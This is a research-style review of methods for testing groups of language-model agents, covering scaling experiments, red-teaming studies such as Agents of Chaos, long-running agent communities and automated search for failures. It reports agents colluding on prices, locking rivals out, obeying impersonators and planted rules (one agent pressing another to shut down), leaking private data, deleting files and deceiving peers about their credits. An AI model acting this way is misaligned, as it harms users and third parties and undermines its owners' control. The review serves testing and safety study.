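A tester can discover this kind of similarity with one agent by starting it 30 times and counting how often it picks each name. If each agent independently has a 60% chance of choosing "mvp-game-loop", the chance that at least two clash over it is 36% with two agents and 91% with five. The risk rises smoothly with the number of agents, so there is no critical size, and the tester can calculate it from single-agent runs. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude.

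The pricing experiment was a Bertrand game, in which three to eight agents acted as sellers with the same costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down to cost. With a private channel, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and they matched prices even without one.

A comparison by size would have been especially useful here, because theory predicts an effect. With n sellers sharing the market at a high price, each gets 1/n of the profit in every round. A seller that undercuts the others gets all of it once and, if they retaliate, nothing afterwards. If a seller values each round's profit at δ times the previous round's, keeping to the agreement is worth it only when

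1/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With three sellers, δ must be at least 0.67, and with eight, at least 0.88, so collusion should become harder as sellers join. If agents collude just as readily in groups of eight or 16, their behaviour depends on something other than this calculation, and adding sellers may not protect customers.

The experiment with rival programming languages had many more repeats, with 120 four-hour runs per model. Anthropic classified each run by how it ended. Some were settled by force, when one agent locked the others out, and some by passivity, when all but one gave up. The remaining runs either ended in a truce, as nearly all of those with Mythos 5 did, or never settled.

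Running time also mattered, because most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours, and a much shorter test might have recorded only the fighting. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. But every run had three agents, so it is unclear whether six could agree.

The experiment on pooling facts shows how a single-agent baseline can help locate the cause of a group's failure. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that every agent knew supported the wrong option, but each agent also held facts of its own that together supported the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent that had all the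 facts was right nearly every time, so the loss came from the discussion and not from an inability to do the reasoning.

Anthropic also kept the number of agents fixed and increased how often a source lied, to see whether behaviour changed. One agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted sources, without being told that one was unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 and fell to 62% for the Sonnet models.

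### Conventions and committed minorities

Simpler games allow many more repeats and much larger groups. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose a name from a list. Both agents gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five rounds and didn't know they belonged to a larger group. Groups of 24 still settled on a single name, as did groups of up to 200.

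Groups tended to settle on a particular name even when individual agents started with no preference. With two names, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first round and 48.7% in their second. Neither figure differs reliably from half. By the third round the figure was 56.3%, because the model responded differently to histories that were mirror images of each other. Interaction within the group then amplified the difference. A tester who checked a single agent with an empty memory would have found no bias.

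Flint Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had settled on one name and added agents that always used the other. The smallest share of such agents that could overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. In comparable experiments with people, the share was about 25%. The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48. That group also had a shorter memory than the others, so the set-up may explain part of the range.

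### Group size as a variable

A year later, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the group directly in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Running thousands of language models would have cost too much, so they simulated the agents instead. With two words and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every history, and the simulated agents chose words by looking up those probabilities. They checked that the simulations closely matched direct runs of the models.

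Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. The size at which the outcome became certain varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay" but groups of six or more preferred "gay", so a study that stopped at five agents would have reported the opposite bias.

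The time groups took to agree also changed with size. Small groups quickly agreed on whichever word got an early lead. At intermediate sizes, where the behaviour was changing, some groups took far longer than the rest. A tester who stops every run at the same point may therefore cut off the slowest groups before they agree.

The shortcut works because an agent can do only two things, so it is possible to list every history. That would be impossible for an agent with a browser and a code repository.

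### Groups that get stuck

In the naming games, each agent interacted with one partner at a time. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, instead showed each agent the opinions of all the others and asked which of two opinions it supported. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, mostly in groups of 50 agents.

Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone supports B to 1 if everyone supports A. The probability that an agent chooses A was close to

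P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own bias towards A. For example, if β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent that sees an evenly divided group chooses A 69% of the time. If 47 of 50 agents support B, it chooses A only 6% of the time. A group that starts out mostly supporting B will therefore tend to stay there, although every member would prefer A if left to itself.

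De Marzo and colleagues took the condition for getting stuck from the physics of magnets, which follow the same equation. A group can be trapped if β is greater than 1 and the size of h is less than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 this limit is about 0.27, so the group in the example can get stuck. More than 60% of opinion pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for a ChatGPT model. In magnets, a larger system stays trapped for longer, which suggests that a test with very few agents could miss the problem because chance soon frees them.

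These runs also show how an average can hide a split. When 25 runs with Gemma started from a moderate majority against the model's preferred opinion, some ended with nearly everyone on one side and some with nearly everyone on the other. Averaging the results would suggest that the groups ended up divided, when almost none of them did.

Like the overloaded server, the groups sometimes failed to recover after the tester removed the disturbance. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50, and the group switched to their opinion and kept it after they left. On another topic, where the model's own bias was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. In some cases, adding stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group was enough to change its opinion permanently.

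### How far to trust these results

The small number of repeats is a serious weakness of the swarm experiments. If a failure occurs in 10% of runs at some size, a tester has a 73% chance of missing it in three runs and needs 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Studies of naming games provide the best evidence about size because they can do 1,000 runs per size, but their tasks are the least realistic, since the agents only choose words.

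Anthropic tested only its own models and decided what to publish. Some of the results are embarrassing, which makes them more credible, but the newest models usually do best, and no outside group has confirmed that ranking. Agents from other companies may behave differently, and so may mixed groups. The study by Kim and colleagues covers three companies' models, although most of its authors work at Google. The naming and opinion studies come from universities and cover several model families, but most of the models are now old.

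Newer Claude models merged most of their code and usually reached a truce, which gives some support to the objection that the next model will solve the problem. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, found much less progress in 41 open models. In Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters, accuracy on single-agent tasks rose from 0.23 to 0.64 between the first and third generations. Accuracy at understanding other people's beliefs and emotions rose only from 0.44 to 0.55, and accuracy at planning with others was largely flat over most of that period. These tests used written questions, though, so they did not test coordination directly.

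Whether a failure persists in the next model probably depends on its cause. Conflicting code changes result from a lack of skill, and better models can learn to avoid them. Conformity may get worse, because De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models follow the majority more closely. The server will still saturate at ten agents unless the new model polls less often. A tester can rerun the old group sizes with each new model, but she should also try larger ones, because the critical size may now lie beyond the range she tested.

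### Extending a trend to larger groups

Testers will often want to know about groups larger than they can run. Extending a trend from smaller groups is reasonable if the same mechanism will operate at the larger size and no shared resource will run out on the way. To check the resources, testers can divide each one's capacity by the amount one agent uses. The smallest result is an upper limit on the group size to which they can extend a trend. In the server example the limit is ten agents, which the tester could have calculated before running any.

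A theory that predicts the result helps identify the mechanism. Flint and colleagues derived equations for an infinitely large group, in which chance no longer affects the outcome. Above the critical size, their simulations matched the equations. Larger groups should then behave the same way, because they differ from the theory only by random variation, which shrinks as a group grows. De Marzo and colleagues measured β and h and used them to predict how many stubborn agents would tip a group. The predictions were close to what they observed.

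A good fit alone is much weaker support. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns T taken by n agents with

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

and predicted about 157 turns for ten agents, with a range of 143 to 172. The formula fits the averages for their five arrangements closely, but those arrangements differ in more than size. For a single agent it gives 5.5 turns, where they measured 7.2. The range reflects only uncertainty about the exponent, and makes no allowance for the possibility that ten agents organise themselves differently from three or four.

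A useful check is to fit the trend to all but the largest size and see whether it predicts the result there. This can show that a trend is wrong, but it can't show that the trend will continue. In the server example, the results for one, two and four agents correctly predict no rejections with eight. The same trend predicts no rejections with 16, but more than a third of requests fail.

Once a tester has found a critical size, she can't use results from below it to predict what happens above it. She has to run a new series of tests at several larger sizes, and behaviour may change again further on. For example, when simulated Llama agents chose between the words "old" and "young", small groups always agreed on one, but large groups often failed to agree.

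If a firm plans to deploy 100 agents but can test only 32, it should treat group sizes from 33 to 100 as untested unless it has a good theory of how the group behaves. It can add agents a few at a time during a supervised pilot, but it should be ready to remove more than it last added, because a group that has got stuck may not recover when it returns to the size where it last worked.

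## Open-ended testing by people and in long-running agent communities

Scaling studies keep the task fixed and change the number of agents. Some failures appear only when someone treats the agents in a way the designers didn't plan for, or when the agents have run long enough for small errors to build up. To find these, people can interact with the agents and try to provoke failures, or leave the agents mostly alone for weeks and then review what happened.

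### Charters, sessions and debriefs

A person who explores software without a plan tends to go over the same ground, and afterwards nobody can tell what she covered. Around 2000, James Bach and his brother Jonathan developed session-based test management to deal with this. It has four parts:

- A charter states in a sentence or two what to explore and what sort of problem to look for. It doesn't prescribe the steps.
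- A session is an uninterrupted period of testing, typically about 90 minutes.
- Notes record what the tester tried, the bugs and open questions she found, and roughly how she divided her time between testing, investigating bugs and setting up.
- In a debrief, the tester talks the session through with a colleague, and they decide on the next charters.

For the purchasing agents, a charter might read: "Pose as a supplier and find out whether anything you send can change whom the payer pays." The tester might email a new bank account number, notice that the buyer has copied it into the shared folder, and spend the rest of the session investigating the folder.

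The record of time shows how much testing produced a list of bugs. Ten 90-minute sessions come to 15 hours, but if the tester spent 70% of that on setup, she tested for only four and a half hours, and a short list of bugs is weak evidence that the system has few.

Unlike most software, agents may also keep working after the tester has stopped, so she should check what is still running at the end of each session and again the next day.

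### Controlled comparisons with scripted testing

In 2007, Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius had 79 software engineering students test an open-source text editor in 90-minute sessions. Each student tested once with test cases written beforehand and once by exploring. They found about seven defects on average when exploring and a little over six with test cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Testing with test cases produced significantly more false reports.

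Wasif Afzal and colleagues reported a larger difference in 2015. In four experiments with 24 practitioners and 46 students, exploratory testers found about eight defects each in 90 minutes, while testers who used documented test cases found about two. The number of false reports did not differ significantly.

The two results probably differ because the students in 2007 had prepared their test cases before the session, while the testers in 2015 had to write theirs during the 90 minutes. Scripted testing seems to find about as many defects per hour of execution as exploratory testing, but the scripts also take time to write. Neither study supports the common worry that exploratory testers raise more false alarms.

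Both studies concern people testing ordinary software, which behaves much the same each time. They are a reason to take exploratory testing seriously, but they don't show how well it works on a group of agents, and nobody appears to have run an equivalent trial with agents.

### Twenty researchers against six agents

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents in a live laboratory environment. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes their findings in eleven case studies.

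The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat, memory, tools and a scheduler. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and unrestricted shell access, which let it run any command on that machine. Each agent could also edit its own instructions. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, and shared a server on the chat service Discord. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a second server. Every agent had an owner, but other people could also message it.

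| Case | What people did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Asked Ash to delete an email containing a password | Ash had no delete function and wiped its own email set-up, but the message survived at the provider |
| Strangers' orders | Asked agents to run commands and hand over emails | The agents mostly complied, and Ash listed 124 emails |
| Private data | Asked Jarvis for whole emails | Jarvis passed on a bank account and social security number |
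| Looping | Told Ash and Flux to keep answering each other | A long exchange |
| Overload | Sent ten emails with large attachments | The email server stopped working |
| Provider's limits | Asked Quinn about politically sensitive news | The model's provider cut the answers off |
| Guilt | Reproached Ash for naming a researcher in public | Ash deleted records and agreed to leave the server |
| False identity | Used the owner's display name in a new channel | Ash deleted its own files and gave away administrator access |
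| Shared skills | Asked Doug to teach Mira to download papers | The two agents solved the problem together |
| Planted rules | Gave Ash a rulebook that an outsider could edit | Ash tried to shut down another agent and removed people from the server |
| Libel | Posed as the owner and invented a threat | Ash emailed the accusation to all its contacts |

One of the eleven cases is a success, and the libel case took place after the two weeks. Most of the others needed only one agent and a person other than its owner. The looping and planted-rules cases are more informative about groups of agents.

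### An exchange of nine days, or one hour

The looping case began with a false alarm. Ash and Flux seemed unable to stop answering each other, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It then turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers decided to try to cause a real loop, and made four attempts:

1. Ash had to check its files until nothing changed. It stopped sensibly after about three minutes.
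2. Ash had to monitor a file that each check would alter. It started two background programs that would run for ever, and reported that the set-up was complete.
3. Ash and Flux compared notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux and published its source code to compare itself with this twin. Ash correctly diagnosed the mistake but didn't step in, and Flux recovered after about six minutes.
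4. A researcher told each agent to answer whatever the other posted and add a question. The agents went on to design a protocol for coordinating with each other.

According to the February paper, the fourth exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In a later version, Shapira and colleagues report that it lasted about one hour, after which the agents ended their own scheduled jobs. The later version links each case to its logs, and a companion page, *Agents of Chaos — Suggestions*, lists corrections proposed after checking the paper against those logs. The shorter figure is presumably correct.

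The agents stopped voluntarily after an hour, rather than continuing for nine days as originally reported, which suggests that agents can sometimes recognise a pointless conversation. The two endless background programs are now the stronger finding. The cost was trivial even in the original account, since 60,000 tokens at $5 per million would be 30 cents, although that count may leave out history that the agents reread at each step.

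### Rules that spread from one agent to another

In the planted-rules case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could edit the document at any time. He added invented holidays on which agents had to behave in particular ways. For one of these, a "security test day", Ash tried to make Flux shut down by sending it manipulative emails.

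Ash also shared the link with Jarvis and explained the rules, although neither the researcher nor the document had told it to. An outsider who controls one agent could therefore influence a second without contacting it. Shapira and colleagues don't report that Jarvis obeyed the rules, so the case shows only how control could spread.

### What one counterexample proves

Shapira and colleagues argue that showing a system is robust takes extensive evidence, but one concrete counterexample is enough to show that it is vulnerable. They write that their goal was "not to statistically estimate failure rates".

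This is convincing for deliberate attacks. Ash refused to act on the constitution about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Even without rewording, an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

The argument is weaker for accidents, because nobody is repeatedly trying to cause them. A firm needs to know whether its agents will start endless programs every day or once in ten years, and that rate can't be estimated from the study. The researchers chose what to try and documented only some of the attempts that failed. They do describe five in which the agents largely held up. In one, the agents Doug and Mira rejected a stranger's claim that their owner's accounts had been stolen. But they checked by messaging the owner's Discord account,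 which a thief would have controlled if the claim had been true.

Session notes would have shown how many sessions there were and how many produced a failure. If each of the twenty researchers had done one session on each of ten working days, there would be 200 sets of notes. The share of sessions with a failure wouldn't be the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers were trying to cause trouble, but it would show how hard the failures were to find. For example, several researchers had failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one of them thought of opening a new channel, where Ash couldn't see its earlier suspicions.

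OpenClaw objected that the researchers had run its software with administrator rights, broad shell access and its guardrails disabled, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. The later version of the paper acknowledges that the agents had fewer restrictions than under the default settings. It also says that the set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which people the owner doesn't trust should have no direct access to the agent's chat channels.

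OpenClaw has an obvious interest in this dispute, but the objection has some merit because the study doesn't measure how safe the software is when people use it as recommended. The study still shows what can go wrong when they don't, and adding an agent to a shared chat is an easy mistake to make.

### More than a year in the AI Village

People started most of what the agents did in *Agents of Chaos*. People steer the agents much less in the AI Village, where o3 invented its list of 93 contacts. Sage, a non-profit, has run the village since April 2025. It gives the agents a goal, such as raising money for charity, and lets them work for a few hours each weekday while anyone can watch.

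Observers found some behavior there that would be hard to provoke in a 90-minute session. Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed its problems to a computer full of bugs, though many came from its own misplaced clicks, and it published a plea for help. In late 2025, Claude agents wrote about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. According to Sage, most contained errors or made-up claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so few of the emails could have reached anyone.

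On Christmas Day 2025, agents whose goal was to perform acts of kindness sent an unsolicited thank-you message to Rob Pike, a well-known programmer, who responded furiously in public. Sage told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. No one had attacked the agents or given them a harmful instruction, and the failure became widely known because Pike complained.

The AI Village is better at finding such incidents than at explaining them, because its models, goals and software keep changing and Sage can't rerun a year under the same conditions. If the agents behave better this spring than last, the cause might be a new model, an easier goal or a correction to their instructions.

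### Five towns run by agents

A simulated community is easier to restart. Emergence AI released one in May 2026 and a second version in September. The company's paper on the May version, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), describes five towns of ten agents each that ran for 15 days. It concludes that safety analysis should cover whole systems of agents as well as individual models. This may well be right, but it also suits Emergence AI, which according to Verdict builds autonomous agents and orchestration systems for businesses.

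The agents could visit more than 40 places and use over 120 tools. They had to spend credits to recharge their energy, and died if it reached zero. They earned credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. They could also change the town's rules if 70% of voters agreed. The initial rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software included tools for punching, stealing and burning down buildings.

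Four towns ran on a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four models.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Violence, theft and arson | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily to the end | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rose quickly until all had died, within four days | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very little | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 acts | 12 |

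The GPT-5-mini agents seem to have failed through neglect. Agents in these towns could die only by running out of energy or by a vote, and the GPT-5-mini agents never voted.

The Claude town looks best except in the last column. Its agents broadcast that they had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent them some, but according to the town's records they still had credits. To find such cases, Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious actions, then compared each claim with the town's records. The comparison was necessary because, of the 28 flags in the mixed town, seven were wrong and nine could not be checked. The count of 18 deceptions in the Claude town excludes another 11 that the agents had declared as experiments.

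Agents in that town also cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, and they added 32 articles to its constitution. This might not count as a failure, but if the agents were supposed to check each other's proposals, a tester should ask why they almost never objected.

### How much the towns can show

Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times", without saying how many, and took their figures from one run per town that they chose as representative. They report that each town's overall outcome was consistent across runs, but the numbers varied. Press reports gave exact counts. For example, Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, put the Grok agents' crimes at 180, a total that describes at most one run. The company's paper warns against using the results to rank models.

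Cost probably explains why there are so few runs. Running ten agents for 15 days takes 3,600 agent-hours, which would cost $43,200 per town at a hypothetical frontier-model price of $12 per agent-hour.

The comparison between models is also uneven. The versions of Grok, Gemini and GPT-5-mini were all built to be fast or cheap, and Grok ran without extended reasoning, while Sonnet 4.6 belongs to a more capable class of model. This may partly explain the Claude town's better record.

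The instructions also encouraged harmful behavior. Agents had to maintain their "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, but also described physical violence as criminal. The "conflict mediator" had instructions to create conflict, and the intelligence specialist's role included the words "Take what you can". A count of crimes in these towns therefore partly measures how each model resolves contradictory instructions, which is a different question from whether agents become violent on their own.

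Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, claims that long-run coordination tends either to lock in or to fail outright. The mixed town fits this pattern poorly, because seven of its agents died while the survivors kept voting and writing rules.

### Whether bad company corrupts agents

Akkil and colleagues claim that agents that followed the rules among copies of the same model behaved differently after long contact with other models, which they call "normative drift". If this drift is real, a developer can't certify a model by testing it only alone or with copies of itself.

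They measured the share of each model's actions that were violent, thefts or arson:

| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |

The 0.04% figure for Claude is three acts out of 8,168, all by one agent, Kade. There were twelve Claude agents, ten in their own town and two in the mixed one, and only Kade broke these rules. If the town made no difference, there would still be a one in six chance that the only rule-breaker was in the mixed town, so this evidence is far too weak to support the claim.

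The Claude agents had not really been compliant in the all-Claude town either, because some of their actions there were deceptive. The paper calls deception a "soft" violation that breaks no explicit rule, but elsewhere lists it among the prohibited acts. Measured by deception, the Claude agents behaved better in the mixed group. The two agents there produced no confirmed deceptions, compared with the three or four expected at the all-Claude town's rate.

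The largest change was an improvement, with Grok agents breaking the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. This is plausible, since agents strongly followed the majority in the opinion experiments by De Marzo and colleagues. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles, so the difference may come from the roles. Individual agents also varied widely. One of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town had a rule-breaking rate of 7.8%, and another had a rate of 0.6%.

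Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, which the paper presents as a possible sign of restraint. A simpler explanation may be that some of the offenders died. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the crimes. Only three agents survived, and both Claude agents seem to have been among them, so at least one of Flora and Mira must have died.

The mixed town is therefore some evidence that the other agents in a town affect how an agent behaves, but very little evidence that they make well-behaved agents behave badly. A proper test would run each town many times and give every model every role. It would also include towns with one outsider among nine agents of the same kind, to see whether the outsider adapts.

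### What people find and what long runs find

People are good at finding ways to misuse agents and confusion over who has authority, because they have their own intentions. They can lie about who they are, exploit an agent's apology or notice that an agent in a new channel doesn't remember the old one. Agents left alone in the AI Village or a simulated town rarely meet anyone who does this. But people mostly try what they can imagine, and a two-week study gives agents little time to form habits.

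Long runs are better at finding persistent false beliefs, requests that agents keep repeating because they work, and norms that nobody set. The division isn't strict. *Agents of Chaos* produced loops because its researchers asked for them, and an outsider's complaint exposed one of the AI Village's failures.

The two formats would probably work best together. After a community has run for a few weeks, testers could enter it with charters based on what the agents have been doing. In the Claude town, a tester could pose as a resident with no credits and see which agents pay, which check the claim, and whether they warn each other. Akkil and colleagues say their platform can stage attacks like this, including phishing and an agent that turns malicious, but their comparison of the five towns doesn't include any.

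Reading the traces may limit this approach more than running the agents does. The two Claude agents in the mixed town took 8,168 actions in total. At ten seconds per action, a person would need almost 23 hours to read them, and the town had eight other agents.

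## Automated search for unexpected behaviour

Human testers can run only a limited number of sessions. A program can instead choose configurations, run them overnight and use each result to pick the next one. Its findings depend heavily on what its author told it to look for.

One approach is to search for the worst outcome. The tester picks a score, such as the number of wrong payments, and a program repeatedly changes the configuration to raise it. This suits known hazards, because someone has to identify a hazard before the program can score it. The search also narrows as it runs, so it may return many versions of the same failure.

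Alternatively, the program can search for variety by trying to produce runs that differ from all earlier ones, whether or not they are bad. Most of these runs will be harmless, and someone has to look through them, but the search can turn up a failure that nobody had thought to score. *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules*, a 2020 paper on self-organising patterns, argues that searching for an objective may be impossible when researchers can't describe beforehand what they want. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules. People had played with it for 40 years before anyone found the first "spaceship" that copies itself.

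### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

Novelty search favours behaviours that differ most from earlier results, without using a performance score. The user defines a distance between two behaviours, and the program ranks each new one by its average distance from its nearest neighbours among earlier results. Suppose the distance is the difference in messages per agent, and three earlier runs had 10, 12 and 50. A run with 200 is on average 169 away from its two nearest neighbours, while a run with 11 is 1 away. The program would build on the run with 200.

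Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a method called MAP-Elites, which draws a map of what is possible. Applied to groups of agents, it would work like this:

1. Choose a few measurable features that describe a run.
2. Divide each feature into intervals, so that together they form a grid of cells.
3. Run some random configurations and put each one in the cell that matches its result.
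4. Pick a configuration from the grid and alter it at random.
5. Run the altered version, measure its features and find its cell.
6. Keep it if the cell is empty. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever configuration scores higher on a chosen measure of performance.
7. Repeat from step 4 until the budget runs out.

The alterations are necessary because nobody knows beforehand which configuration leads to which cell. The standard version picks a cell at random in step 4. A later variant prefers cells that few runs have reached, since configurations close to an unusual one are more likely to be unusual too. This variant also needs no performance score, so it suits failures that nobody has defined better than the standard version does.

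### Three iterations on a small grid

Suppose the purchasing firm describes each run by the share of tasks its agents complete and the number of messages per agent. With three intervals for each measure, the grid has nine cells. The program starts with three configurations, all of which complete over two-thirds of their tasks. Two use fewer than 10 messages per agent, while the third, which has six agents, uses 40.

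1. The six-agent configuration is in the rarer cell, so the program alters it by doubling the number of agents. The 12 agents complete 70% of their tasks with 150 messages each. That cell was empty, so the program keeps the configuration.
2. Two cells now have one visit each. The program happens to pick the 12-agent configuration and removes the shared folder. The agents have to ask each other for every supplier's details, and complete 20% of their tasks with 400 messages each. This cell was empty too.
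3. Three cells now have one visit each. The program picks the newest and halves the number of tasks. The agents complete 30% with 350 messages each, which falls in the same cell as before. The program keeps one of the two configurations at random, and is now less likely to come back to that cell.

The grid now shows this many visits:

| Tasks completed | Under 10 messages | 10 to 99 messages | 100 or more |
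|---|---|---|---|
| Over two-thirds | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One-third to two-thirds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Under one-third | 0 | 0 | 2 |

This search will move on from the 12 chattering agents and may reach the bottom left cell, where agents complete little and hardly communicate. A group there might have given up without telling anyone. A search for the lowest completion rate would instead have kept trying to lower the 12 agents' rate from 20% to zero.

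The cell may also stay empty, and the grid does not show why. Mouret and Clune give two possible reasons: no configuration can produce that result, or the search failed to find one that can.

### Breaking simulations on purpose

Researchers were testing their own simulation models with automated search long before language-model agents existed. In *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*, Miller (1998) proposed using automated search to find ways to "break" a model's conclusions. Miller tried this on World3, a model of global dynamics, and found small changes that had powerful effects. World3 has no individual agents, but the method applies equally well to models that do.

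Miller's tests search for the largest departure from what the model normally predicts. *Beyond Corroboration* (Chérel, Cottineau and Reuillon, 2015) lists three drawbacks of this approach for finding unexpected behaviour. The search stays close to the model's usual settings, needs a reference result to depart from, and narrows towards one answer. The paper's own method, Pattern Space Exploration, is the variant that builds on rarely visited cells. It counts the results in each cell and favours parents from cells with low counts. It then mixes the settings of two parents and randomly alters the combination.

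They tested it on simulated flocks of 128 birds. The search could vary five settings, such as how far a bird can see and how sharply it can turn. They described each result by the size of the largest flock, how much neighbours moved relative to each other, and the birds' average speed. Physicists had already described five kinds of collective motion in such models, from birds flying independently to a flock that moves as a rigid block, so they could compare the search's results with a known answer.

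The search found all five. It also found far more distinct patterns than three ordinary ways of sampling the settings, which missed different things:

- A regular grid of settings missed many patterns in which neighbours moved around within the group.
- Latin hypercube and Sobol sampling, two standard ways of spreading points evenly, had trouble finding flocks that contracted while moving fast.

The other methods found only a few patterns that Pattern Space Exploration had missed.

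Sampling settings evenly can easily miss a behaviour that needs an unusual combination of them. If a pattern appears only when each of five settings is within a particular tenth of its range, it occupies 1/100,000 of the space, and a random sample of 100,000 combinations would have a 37% chance of missing it. A search that builds on rare results can reach the pattern in steps, provided that settings close to the right ones already produce something unusual. If they don't, the search has nothing to guide it towards the pattern, which is one reason why Chérel and colleagues warn against reading a slower rate of discovery as a sign that little remains to be found.

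### Football players who pass to offside teammates

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to a team of AI agents. The researchers used their method, MADRID, to search for weaknesses in TiZero, a system that had learned to play simulated eleven-a-side football over 45 days of training. TiZero isn't a language model, and the study is now mainly of historical interest, but it is a clear example of a search finding weaknesses that ordinary tests had missed.

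Each configuration was a starting position: the coordinates of 20 players and the ball. The search divided the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. For every cell it kept a separate entry for each of 51 reference teams, made up of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots. The score was an estimate of regret, meaning how much better another team would have done from the same position:

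regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V(A, B) is 1 if team A scores against team B, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither scores. Suppose an earlier version of TiZero scores from some position, but neither side scores from there when TiZero plays against itself. The regret is 1 − 0 = 1. If TiZero puts the ball in its own net instead, the regret is 1 − (−1) = 2.

On random starting positions the average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero looked at least as good as every reference team. But MADRID found positions with high regret all over the pitch. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, scored own goals under no pressure, and let a slow-running opponent get past three defenders. Across all reference teams, the weaker side scored in about 70% of the positions the search kept.

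Samvelyan and colleagues also ran a version that kept the same grid but drew every new position at random. It did about as well at first but then fell behind, which suggests that the result came partly from altering earlier finds, not just from keeping the grid.

Regret is useful because it requires no definition of good football. If a weaker team does better from the same position, TiZero has made some kind of mistake. Testers of language-model agents could do the same by running an older model from the same starting state and examining the cases where it does better. But football has goals and a clear winner, and many of the important failures in agent groups are harder to measure.

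Researchers soon applied the approach to language models. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) does so after a chapter on MADRID. The best-known successor is Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and others published in 2024. It fills a grid of harm types and attack styles with prompts that get a chatbot to misbehave, using one language model to alter the prompts and another to judge the answers. Rainbow Teaming targets a single model, though, and there still seems to be no search that fills such a grid with configurations of many language-model agents.

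### ProbeAgent

*ProbeAgent* is one of the most thorough current systems, but it tests only single agents. Each of the 22 configurations it examined was one model in one harness. The search starts from 14 benchmark tasks, builds new tasks from them and runs the agent on these. When exploring, it picks the task category with the fewest tests so far, a coarse version of favouring rare cells. When a new kind of failure appears, it builds three "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected cause and change the surroundings.

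Across 347 generated environments, the system collected 1,244 explained failures. It sorted them into 565 groups by cause and described 536 of them. Some descriptions are quite specific. In one, an agent repeatedly planned a tool call without making it. In another, an agent that had been asked for a data file kept researching until the run ended and never created the file.

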